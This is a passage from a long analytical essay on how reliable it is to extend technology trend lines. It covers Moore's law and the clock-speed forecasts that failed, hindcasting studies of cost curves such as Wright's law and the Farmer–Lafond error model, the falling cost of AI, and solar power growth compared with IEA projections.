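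Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* quantifies the change. Each generation used to allow 2.8 times as many switching events per unit of energy, enough for twice the transistors at 1.4 times the clock speed. More recent generations allowed only twice as many, enough to double the transistors but not to raise the clock speed. Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. These help only with work that software can divide among them.

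### Who saw it coming

Engineers knew about the leakage problem from the start. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces the warnings, including one in Dennard's own 1974 paper that current below the threshold doesn't scale as desired. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues judged that leakage would remain a fairly minor problem until 2004, the last year their guidelines covered. A standard textbook from the same year said that power was becoming a dominant concern and that no new technology seemed likely to relieve it soon. A 1999 University of Washington course slide, *So far, the scaling trends are exponential*, said that the growth in transistor counts might continue to the end of scaling but the growth in clock speed would not.

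Turning these warnings into a forecast proved much harder. In February 2001 Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, showed that continuing the trends to 2008 would produce chips that used too much power for any practical use. He said "business as usual" would not work and recommended putting several processors on one chip. Yet he ended the same talk by predicting that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz (billions of steps a second). Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors but ran at 3.3 GHz.

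His talk suggests why he trusted the line over his own warning. In 1989 Intel had predicted that processors in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4, which came out in late 2000, had 42 million and ran at 1,500 MHz. Gelsinger concluded that Intel had clearly underestimated the potential gains. Like Becker's forecasters, he had learned from experience to trust the trend. Intel's transistor forecasts were good both times, but its clock-speed forecasts were about six times too low the first time and at least six times too high the second.

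The semiconductor industry's shared roadmap made the same mistake. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) drew on 839 experts from five regions. The table compares its clock speeds with those from the 1999 edition, as reported in Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The last column compares the 2001 figures with 4 GHz, which Gropp gives as the approximate practical limit since 2006.

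| Year | 1999 edition (GHz) | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2001 edition ÷ 4 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 7.2 |

A few chips have gone faster, and some desktop processors now exceed 6 GHz in short bursts, but nothing on sale is close to 28.8 GHz. A companion chapter to the roadmap, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001), said that power limited the size of chips and projected that the number of cores would double with each generation. But the roadmap's experts didn't apply a power limit to the clock forecast until 2007. In 2006, two years after actual clock speeds had flattened, the forecast was still 20 GHz by 2012. Gropp's slides include an assessment that these projections were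 right about how fast the transistors could switch. The projections had left out the power needed to run a billion transistors at that speed.

Futurists then treated the roadmap's projections as data. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a logarithmic chart of clock speed that runs to 2016. The chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, shows that the points from 2001 onwards came from the 2002 roadmap. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that actual speeds fell far short of those points.

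Someone who insisted on a mechanism would have rightly rejected the forecast of 28.8 GHz in 2001, but would also have wrongly given up on smaller transistors in 1977 and again in the 1990s. Asking what would have to change for each limit to give way helps distinguish these cases. The lithography limit depended on lenses, coatings and factory skill, which were all improving, while the leakage limit depended on temperature, which chip designers could do little about.

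Even so, the leakage limit looked less final in 2001 than it does now. Naffziger (2006) notes in a slide that the industry had solved earlier power problems by changing the type of transistor, first from bipolar to NMOS and then to CMOS. A forecaster could reasonably have expected a third change. The best reason to doubt it was that no replacement for CMOS was close to production, whereas researchers had been working on new gate insulators since the mid-1990s. People could have checked both facts at the time, without knowing how either problem would turn out.

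### A line that people work to keep

Some people think Moore's law held because the industry had decided it should. Allan (2010) reproduces the roadmap's official definition, which mentions that some view the law as a "self-fulfilling" prophecy. The 2001 roadmap openly uses the line as a target. It addresses what the industry must develop to "stay on Moore's Law", and it marks in red the targets that nobody yet knows how to meet. According to the roadmap, its top-level targets are there partly to stop the technical working groups from being too conservative.

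A shared target could plausibly help chip companies and their suppliers coordinate. A company planning a chip factory needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software to be ready at about the same time, but suppliers don't want to develop them years before anyone will buy. A published trend line gives all of them the same date to aim for. A company that falls behind the line loses sales to competitors and has a strong reason to spend more, while one that gets too far ahead may find that its suppliers aren't ready. Both pressures would make the actual trend straighter than the underlying technical progress.

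Expectations can also help end a trend. Henderson cites research on disk drives in which companies that believed a component was near its limit moved their money to a rival technology, which helped make the belief true.

But a target can't explain the whole trend. Transistor counts were already doubling before Moore wrote about them in 1965. The 2001 roadmap projected three years between chip generations, but Intel kept delivering a new one about every two years for another decade. Clock speed is stronger evidence still. It was in the same roadmap, with the same experts and commercial pressure behind it. The spreadsheet for the 2003 edition even had an exponential clock target built in and adjusted other quantities to meet it, but none of this raised the clock speed of real processors.

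A trend that people are working to maintain deserves more trust to survive small setbacks, because someone will pay to correct them. But it also gives less warning when progress becomes harder, because the first sign is a rise in the money and researchers needed to maintain the trend, which transistor counts don't show. In 2001, Gelsinger put the cost of a modern factory at well over $2 billion, and the most advanced ones now cost more than $20 billion. The number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law has also grown enormously.

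People can also keep to a target in name after they have stopped meeting it. Chip generations used to take their names from the size of a feature on the chip, but nothing on a "2-nanometre" chip is 2 nanometres in the sense a 1990s engineer would have meant. A forecaster who extrapolated from the names would be projecting a marketing convention rather than the size of chip features.

### Whether the law has ended

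Whether Moore's law has ended as of 2026 depends on which quantity is meant and on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's main AI processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, on two pieces of about the same size joined in one package. That is a doubling every 2.1 years per package, almost exactly Moore's 1975 rate, but every 4.2 years per piece of silicon.

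The newest manufacturing process increases density less than earlier ones did. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025, about three years after the previous one. It advertises roughly 15% more density for a typical mix of circuits. At that rate, doubling the density would take five generations.

The strongest case that Moore's law has ended rests on cost per transistor. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which this cost had hardly fallen since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Intel has published more favourable figures for its own factories, and companies don't disclose enough about their costs for outsiders to settle the matter. If Shah's figures are right, the decline in cost per component, which was Moore's starting point, largely stopped more than a decade ago, while transistor counts kept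 rising.

Computation per dollar is still improving. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that it grows by about 30% a year for AI chips at a given numerical precision, doubling about every two and a half years. A 29% annual fall in the cost of each transistor would give 41% a year if performance rose in proportion. Some AI chips have gained much more by using less precise arithmetic, but that can't continue indefinitely because precision can only be reduced so far. Memory has done worse. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that growth in memory capacity per dollar was slowing in the early 2010s, and prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought up the supply.

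Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2022 that Moore's law was dead. Gelsinger, by then running Intel, said it was alive, though in 2023 he conceded that a doubling now took closer to three years. Both had commercial reasons for their answers. Huang was defending the price of Nvidia's new graphics cards, and Gelsinger was raising money for factories whose value depended on transistors continuing to shrink.

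## Cost trends in dozens of technologies, tested by hindcasting

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so its record is a poor guide to how well trend lines usually hold up. A fairer test applies the same rules to many trend lines, including unremarkable ones. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford have run such tests on the costs of several dozen products. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and checking it against what followed.

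Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) studied 62 technologies, from transistors to gas pipelines and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They had 10 to 39 years of annual data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For each starting year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data, forecast costs in later years, and recorded each forecast's error on a logarithmic scale.

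### Six laws and a near tie

The oldest of the six is Wright's law, or the experience curve. Theodore Wright studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936 and proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made (cumulative production) doubles. People usually explain this as learning by doing. In the general form of Moore's law that Nagy and colleagues tested, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced.

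| Law | What cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright, lagged | cumulative production a year earlier | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | annual production | worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual and cumulative production | worse at long range |
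| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | large, inconsistent errors |

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another. A richer model does not necessarily forecast better. Nordhaus's formula, which combines Wright's law with Moore's, fitted past data well but predicted new data so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

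This comparison in effect tested whether a trend line forecasts better when it has a causal mechanism, since Wright's law attributes falling costs to growing production while Moore's law relates them only to time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They gave the Wright's-law forecasts the true production figures for the years ahead, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, the errors were only slightly smaller than those from Moore's law. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. However, the paper cites an earlier study, Alberth (2008), that found the experience curve (Wright's law) vastly superior.

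### How a line in time can hide a cause

Devendra Sahal had explained the tie in 1979, decades before these hindcasts. Suppose cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially:

cost = A × e^(−at)

cumulative production = B × e^(gt)

Cumulative production can then stand in for time. Solving the second equation for t and substituting the result into the first gives a cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. Such data will therefore fit both laws.

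Transistors fit this relationship closely. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, a was 0.498 and g was 0.582, so the power should be −0.856. When they estimated it directly from cost and production, they got −0.849. Cumulative production doubled about every 14 months, so a 39% fall in a transistor's cost each year is equivalent to a fall of about 45% with each doubling.

The forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law diverge if the pace of production changes. If the growth rate g halved, cost would still fall by 39% a year under Moore's law, but by only 22% under Wright's law. After five years, cost would be at 8% of its starting value under Moore's law and 29% under Wright's law, although both fit the earlier data equally well. This difference matters because recessions and governments change the pace of production quite often.

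The ordinary ups and downs of production aren't enough to separate the two laws, because a running total smooths them out. For PVC, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 14 percentage points for production but only about 2 for cumulative production. Nordhaus's formula has to estimate separate effects for time and cumulative production even though the two have risen almost together, which is probably why its fit to the past was so misleading.

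Production that rose and then fell for reasons unrelated to cost would settle the matter, but the database of Nagy and colleagues had no good examples. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found them in American military production during the Second World War. Because the armed forces bought what the fighting required, these examples also avoid a problem in studies of peacetime products, where lower prices raise demand, so falling costs can cause production to rise as well as result from it. Orders for Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

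A study using 152 monthly series on labour productivity, and cost data for more than 500 products, attributed roughly half the decline in costs to accumulated experience and half to the passage of time. The passage of time covers all improvements that didn't depend on making more of the product, such as methods borrowed from other industries. If the same split applied to transistors, halving the growth of production would slow the decline in their cost from 39% a year to about 31%, which is between the predictions of Moore's law and Wright's law and closer to Moore's.

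That calculation is only illustrative, since the split differed a great deal between products. An earlier study of the B-17 bomber found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped rising when production was cut back, but that result didn't generalise to the larger dataset. The wartime evidence also doesn't show how experience lowers costs. Practice on the factory floor might lower them, or large expected orders might justify more spending on research. In chemicals, Sinclair and colleagues found that costs followed cumulative production most closely for products with their own research projects. Wright's law therefore has no settled explanation, even where it holds.

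Extending the cost trend over time is simpler and requires no production forecast, so a forecaster can do that unless they have good reason to think the pace of production will change.

### Putting error bars on a trend line

The tie between the two laws doesn't show how accurate either one is. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how much error to expect from extending a trend line, then tested that calculation on 53 technologies. Their trend line used no information about causes.

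The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat any departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond replaced this with a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation K, called the volatility. Unlike deviations from an ordinary fitted line, these shocks never wear off. If a shortage raises a product's cost by 20% this year, the fitted line implies a return to the old path, but in a random walk all later improvements start from the higher cost. The forecast therefore starts from the latest actual cost and continues at the average rate of the last m yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last points of that period.

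For a forecast τ years ahead, there are two sources of error:

1. **Future shocks.** Each adds K² to the expected squared error, so τ years of them add K² × τ.
2. **A wrong estimate of the drift.** An average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m. The mistake repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to τ, and its square grows with τ². This adds K² × τ²/m.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few data points, which makes large surprises more likely. In units of the estimated volatility squared, the expected squared error is:

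(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, this comes to 2.4 for one year ahead, 20 for five years and 200 for twenty. The square roots give typical errors of about 1.5, 4.5 and 14 times the volatility. The two sources of error are equal when τ = m, meaning that the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. This is also the default lifetime of a trend under the Lindy rule. In longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend's true slope.

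### How well the predicted errors matched

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon.

They put this down to autocorrelation, a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. Shocks that come in runs cancel out less than independent ones do. They added a parameter θ, the fraction of one year's shock that carries over into the next, and the expected squared error became:

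(m − 1)/(m − 3) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to 0 gives the earlier formula. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual errors at horizons of 3 to 20 years and were slightly too small at 1 and 2 years. The distribution of errors, including the share of very large ones, also had roughly the predicted shape.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to produce this match, which makes it less impressive. When they estimated θ from the cost series, they got about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value as too low to explain the errors. Something other than runs of good and bad years, such as rates of progress that shift over time, may be making the forecasts worse, and the higher θ may be compensating for it. Still, a single value of θ fitted all twenty horizons, which was not guaranteed.

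At long horizons, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which is the direction sceptics expect. But the bias was statistically indistinguishable from zero up to 11 years ahead, and few products had enough data to test longer periods.

Forecast errors also shrank as the record length m rose from 4 to 16, about as fast as one would expect if each product improved at a constant underlying rate. For a typical product in this sample, fitting the whole record worked better than fitting only the last few years, whereas for Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast the recent trend did better. One AI forecast can't overturn a result from thousands of hindcasts, but AI's underlying rate of improvement may not be constant.

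### A worked example

Suppose a product's cost has halved every year for seven years and someone forecasts the next three. The forecast is an eightfold fall.

Halving each year gives a drift of −0.69 on a natural logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies were also more erratic, and fitted a straight line to the relation: volatility is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. That gives 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.69, or about 0.55. With m = 7 and τ = 3:

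- (m − 1)/(m − 3) = 6/4 = 1.5
- τ + τ²/m = 3 + 9/7 = 4.29
- expected squared error = 1.5 × 4.29 = 6.43, whose square root is 2.54
- typical error = 2.54 × 0.55 = 1.39, and e^1.39 is about 4

So the typical error is a factor of 4 in either direction, and the cost might plausibly fall anywhere from twofold to 32-fold. Allowing for autocorrelation widens the factor to about 5.7 and leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that the product will be no cheaper in three years. Although the approximation is rough with so few data points, it is safe enough to conclude that a short record of fast progress is good evidence that progress will continue but poor evidence of how much there will be.

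But the answer depends heavily on the volatility, and 0.55 may be too high. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving and most erratic technology in the sample, had a volatility of 0.83 and pulls the fitted line upwards. Hard disks and transistors improved nearly as fast as the product in this example, but their volatilities were only 0.32 and 0.24. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same data, which gives a volatility of 0.39. That reduces the typical error, before accounting for autocorrelation, from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2.7. At the transistor's volatility, the error would be a factor of 1.8.

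A forecaster who has the product's own history can measure its volatility directly. This model gives a narrower forecast range to a trend line that has fluctuated less, so a straighter line justifies some trust even if its causes are unexplained.

### What the sample leaves out

The hindcasts are the best evidence for extending unexplained trend lines, so it matters which technologies they included. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, maize and refined sugar, as well as nuclear power, whose cost in the United States had roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts had forecast American nuclear costs too low by a factor of about three.

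Dropping these is reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but it uses hindsight. The test for improvement covered each whole series, including the years that the hindcasts were predicting. Somebody forecasting halfway through a series would not have known that the product would pass. It is hard to tell how much this makes the forecasts look better than they were. A random walk might have forecast sugar well by predicting little change. Farmer and Lafond did check that their results held up when they discarded half the technologies at random, but they drew from the 53 that had passed, so the check doesn't show how much excluding the others mattered.

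They also chose technologies largely by whether data were available, as did Nagy and colleagues. Lafond and colleagues concede that their database comes from experience curves published by others and is not a representative sample. People are more likely to collect and publish figures for a product whose cost is falling than for one that nobody could make cheaper.

Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series end before the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Manufacturers make many of these chemicals from oil or gas, so that price rise is the event most likely to have changed many of the sample's trends. The sample's series are also short, often only 15 or 20 years, so few of them can show whether a trend lasts for several decades.

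Some of the technologies went through sudden changes of trend, and Farmer and Lafond left these in. Their error estimates include the forecast errors these changes caused, so they already allow for a sceptic's worry that a trend might just stop. But they allow only for the average risk across these products. If a forecaster knows that a particular driver of a product's trend is about to run out, that product is no longer a random draw from the sample, and the average understates its risk.

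Farmer and Lafond showed that forecasts could work reasonably well without "direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". But they expected causal theories to do better eventually, and offered their method as a benchmark for those theories to beat.

### Other reviews of technology forecasts

Cost per unit is unusually easy to forecast and to score. Many technology forecasts are instead about whether and when something will exist, and reviews of those are less precise. In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication had proved right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright thought computing did well because its forecasters could rely on long, steady trends in the underlying components.

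Shannon Fye and three colleagues compared forecasts by method in 2013. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. More of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This fits the record of Moore's law fairly well, since engineers correctly identified why clock speeds would stall but got the date wrong. The comparison is weaker evidence than the hindcasts, though, because forecasters choose their own questions and tend to use trend lines where a good trend already exists.

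*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of the Oxford group's work on time-series models of cost and performance and sets out what remains to be done. Lafond's institute, INET Oxford, has since begun a programme to study the energy transition and how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

### AI costs are off the scale

AI costs are falling at a rate well outside the range anyone has tested so far. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On a natural logarithmic scale, this is a drift of −2.56 a year, three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample. Costs fell by more than 12% a year for only five of their 53 technologies: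 DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes.

Farmer and Lafond's method is hard to apply to AI costs. Their straight-line relation between speed and volatility gives a volatility of nearly 2, while their curve gives 1, and there are no data at such speeds to show which is closer. The record is also too short. With only three yearly changes, m − 3 is zero and the expected squared error is infinite. Quarterly figures would provide more data points, but shocks probably carry over more strongly between quarters than between years, and their value of θ comes from annual data.

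Rates of decline also vary widely around the average. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found annual declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance, and noted that the fastest had appeared only in the latest year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by other researchers that put the decline at about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that a 75% score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, over six times the average pace, so a forecaster's trend line would have depended heavily on the benchmark chosen.

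Even a reliable forecast of these costs would show only how cheap an existing ability will become, not when a model will first do something no model can do today. METR's time horizon is about the second question, and the hindcasts offer little guidance on it because the databases consist almost entirely of costs per unit. They include transistor costs, for example, but not processor clock speed.

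## Solar power: trend lines against expert forecasts

The hindcasts mostly compared one formula with another. Solar power is a harder test for trend lines, because they can be compared with two decades of expert projections from detailed causal models. The best-known projections are in the yearly *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA), an adviser to the governments of mostly rich countries, produces with a large simulation of energy markets. Until 2025, extending the trend line predicted how much solar power the world would build far better than the outlooks did. In 2026 growth stopped, partly for reasons the IEA had given years before.

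### Projections that stayed flat

In 2000 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts (GW) of total solar capacity by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world added roughly that much in 2010 alone. In its 2011 outlook, the agency projected that solar panels would generate 740 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). They generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, or just over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

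The projections of yearly additions were no more accurate. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) recounts that in early 2016 the IEA expected additions of about 50 GW a year, followed by a decline. Additions reached 97 GW in 2017. The main scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook still showed them falling slowly to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

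Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made these misses famous with a chart that he kept updating. Each projection on it starts at the latest actual figure and stays almost level, while the real curve keeps rising. He points out in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) that every outlook since 2002 had assumed little growth or a contraction. Scott Alexander uses the chart in Astral Codex Ten to mock people who assume that growth will flatten now because they know it must flatten eventually.

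The IEA had considered the trend line and rejected it. Soon after the 2018 outlook, the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* noted that additions had grown by 27% a year for five years. At that pace, additions would exceed 2,100 GW a year in 2030, an unprecedented rate of construction. The table extends the same line from 97 GW in 2017. The actual figure for 2024 comes from *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jaeger-Waldau, 2025). The higher figure for 2025 and the latest forecasts, from the IEA and the research company BloombergNEF, come from *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026).

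| Year | IEA's 2018 outlook (GW added) | 27% line (GW added) | Actual or latest forecast (GW added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90–100 | 199 | about 140 |
| 2024 | 90–100 | 517 | almost 600 |
| 2025 | 90–100 | 656 | 605–634 |
| 2026 | 90–100 | 834 | 547–556 (forecast) |
| 2030 | 90–100 | 2,169 | 632–658 (forecast) |

For 2025, the trend line was less than 10% too high, while the outlook was too low by a factor of more than six. The line's accuracy that year was partly luck, since it had been about 40% too high in 2020 and too low in 2024. It is now about 50% too high for 2026.

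The choice of trend line also matters. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. Solar supplies only about 8% of electricity, which is only part of energy use, so it is nowhere near that level. The thirty-year line overshot badly, while the five-year line did well for eight years.

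### Why the projections ran low

In its main scenario, the IEA assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced and renew them when they expired. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared this scenario with two others, one assuming weaker policies and one assuming stronger policies. He found that projected solar additions in 2040 depended heavily on the policies assumed, and concluded that the agency treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, perhaps the only one.

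Solar panels get 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 400 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for another twenty years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings, and cut the cost by 44–52%. The IEA's projection therefore implied that panels would roughly halve in price without any growth in annual demand. Koomey saw a second contradiction, because if policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have kept the growth going.

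Falling costs also changed policy. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar capacity by 2020. By the end of 2016 it had raised the target to 105 GW, and officials later discussed 210 GW or more. Cheaper panels made larger targets affordable, which led to more production and even cheaper panels. The IEA called this a "virtuous cycle" in the same article in which it rejected exponential growth. It then added up the existing policy goals of China, the United States, the European Union, Japan and India, and found that they required only about 70 GW a year.

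A trend line accounts for a feedback that speeds up growth even if nobody has identified it, because the feedback was already affecting the past data. A causal model contains only what its builders put in. If they leave out such a feedback, every projection will be too low, however detailed the rest of the model is. The trend line's weakness is that it doesn't show which feedback is driving growth or what might interrupt it.

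The IEA's other arguments were better. Solar panels in the same region generate at about the same time, so each new panel adds power when it is already plentiful. In the agency's simulation of India, solar electricity becomes cheaper than coal power by 2025, but loses competitiveness after 2030 because its midday output is worth less. Low cost also doesn't guarantee growth. Onshore wind power cost about 30% less than solar in 2017, yet yearly additions had fallen from 65 GW to 44 GW in two years.

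### A scenario is not a forecast

Hoekstra reports in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that the agency's standard reply to critics is that its outlook describes what would happen under current policies and doesn't predict what will happen. These are different claims, because "If policy stays fixed, additions will stay at 100 GW" could be true even if additions rise sixfold, provided that policy changed.

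Hoekstra answers that this defence only works if governments added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they didn't always do. The defence also makes the projections almost impossible to check, since the condition never holds for long. The IEA also publishes actual forecasts, and these have been too low as well. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* describes how far the agency had to raise one of them. BloombergNEF raised its forecasts too. In 2019 it forecast that the world would add 124–157 GW of solar in 2021, but by the time PV Tech published *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, it had raised this to 160–209 GW.

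The IEA's model was better at forecasting total energy demand than solar power. A review of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, covered by pv magazine, found that the demand projections were largely accurate. Demand changes slowly, and no feedback makes it double every three years.

### Models that had the feedback and capped it

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together, to find cheap ways of meeting climate targets. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections, made by nine teams using these models, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which compounds to 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average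 projected rate.

Many of these models did include Wright's law, by which costs fall as cumulative production grows. But in a model where low costs increase deployment and deployment lowers costs, solar power can expand faster than anyone could physically build it. Modellers prevented this by limiting how fast solar could grow and setting floors on its cost. Actual costs then fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and think overly strict limits are an important reason the projections were so far off. The modellers had the right mechanism but guessed its limits, and those guesses largely determined the results.

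Way and colleagues avoid the loop by choosing a path for deployment themselves and using Wright's law only to calculate what solar power would cost along it. In hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within their 95% ranges. They also cite a 2010 forecast that used a simple version of Wright's law and came much closer to 2020 solar costs than the big models did. But the hindcasts used actual deployment figures, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted how much solar power the world would build, which is what the IEA got wrong.

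Extrapolating the cost trend was more accurate than the models but also underestimated the fall. Solar costs had fallen by about 10% a year for decades, and at that rate they would have fallen by 65% over those ten years, compared with the actual 80%.

### Experts against formulas

Researchers can also forecast costs through expert elicitation, asking specialists for a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested elicitations against four simple statistical methods that predicted cost from either cumulative deployment or time. They made forecasts from the data available at past dates, up to ten years back, and compared them with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies.

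The formulas' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower, so the experts seem to be overconfident as well as less accurate.

For five of the six technologies, both approaches forecast higher costs than the actual costs in 2019. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that widespread policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are far from independent, because the same change would have thrown off all the forecasts. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that formulas usually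 beat experts.

### A price forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond used their random-walk method to forecast the price of solar modules from data up to 2013. The price was then $0.82 per watt of capacity and had been falling by about 10% a year. Twelve years later, the median forecast is:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12) = $0.25 in 2013 dollars

With their allowance for autocorrelation, the 95% range runs from about $0.05 to $1.27.

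In 2025 Chinese factories were exporting modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is near the bottom of the forecast range, and under the method a price that low had only about a one in fifteen chance. The price had fallen by about 18% a year, nearly twice as fast as the trend. A price inside the range only mildly supports the method, because the top of the range is about 25 times the bottom.

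Prices vary by country. In the United States, they rose 35% in three months before new import measures in December 2026, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Chinese export prices would have to roughly triple from their 2025 level to reach the median forecast for 2026. Some increase is likely because many manufacturers were selling at a loss in 2025.

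Faster growth in production can't explain why solar prices fell below the trend. The Wright's-law forecast by Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would double about every 2.2 years, though they acknowledged that most experts expected growth to slow. Growth did slow somewhat, with the doubling of installed capacity up to the end of 2024 taking nearly three years, but prices still fell faster than before.

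### Whether solar was a lucky choice

Experts were too pessimistic about solar costs but far too optimistic about American nuclear costs, which rose. Anyone who expected nuclear builders to learn by doing, as solar manufacturers did, would also have been too optimistic. Extending the trend in nuclear costs would have worked better, because those costs weren't falling.

Extrapolating the growth of nuclear power would have failed, however. Way and colleagues note that nuclear power was spreading in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind have recently, and then it levelled off. They also say that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies stay roughly constant. People discuss solar power so much partly because it is an exception, so its record makes trend lines look more reliable than they generally are.

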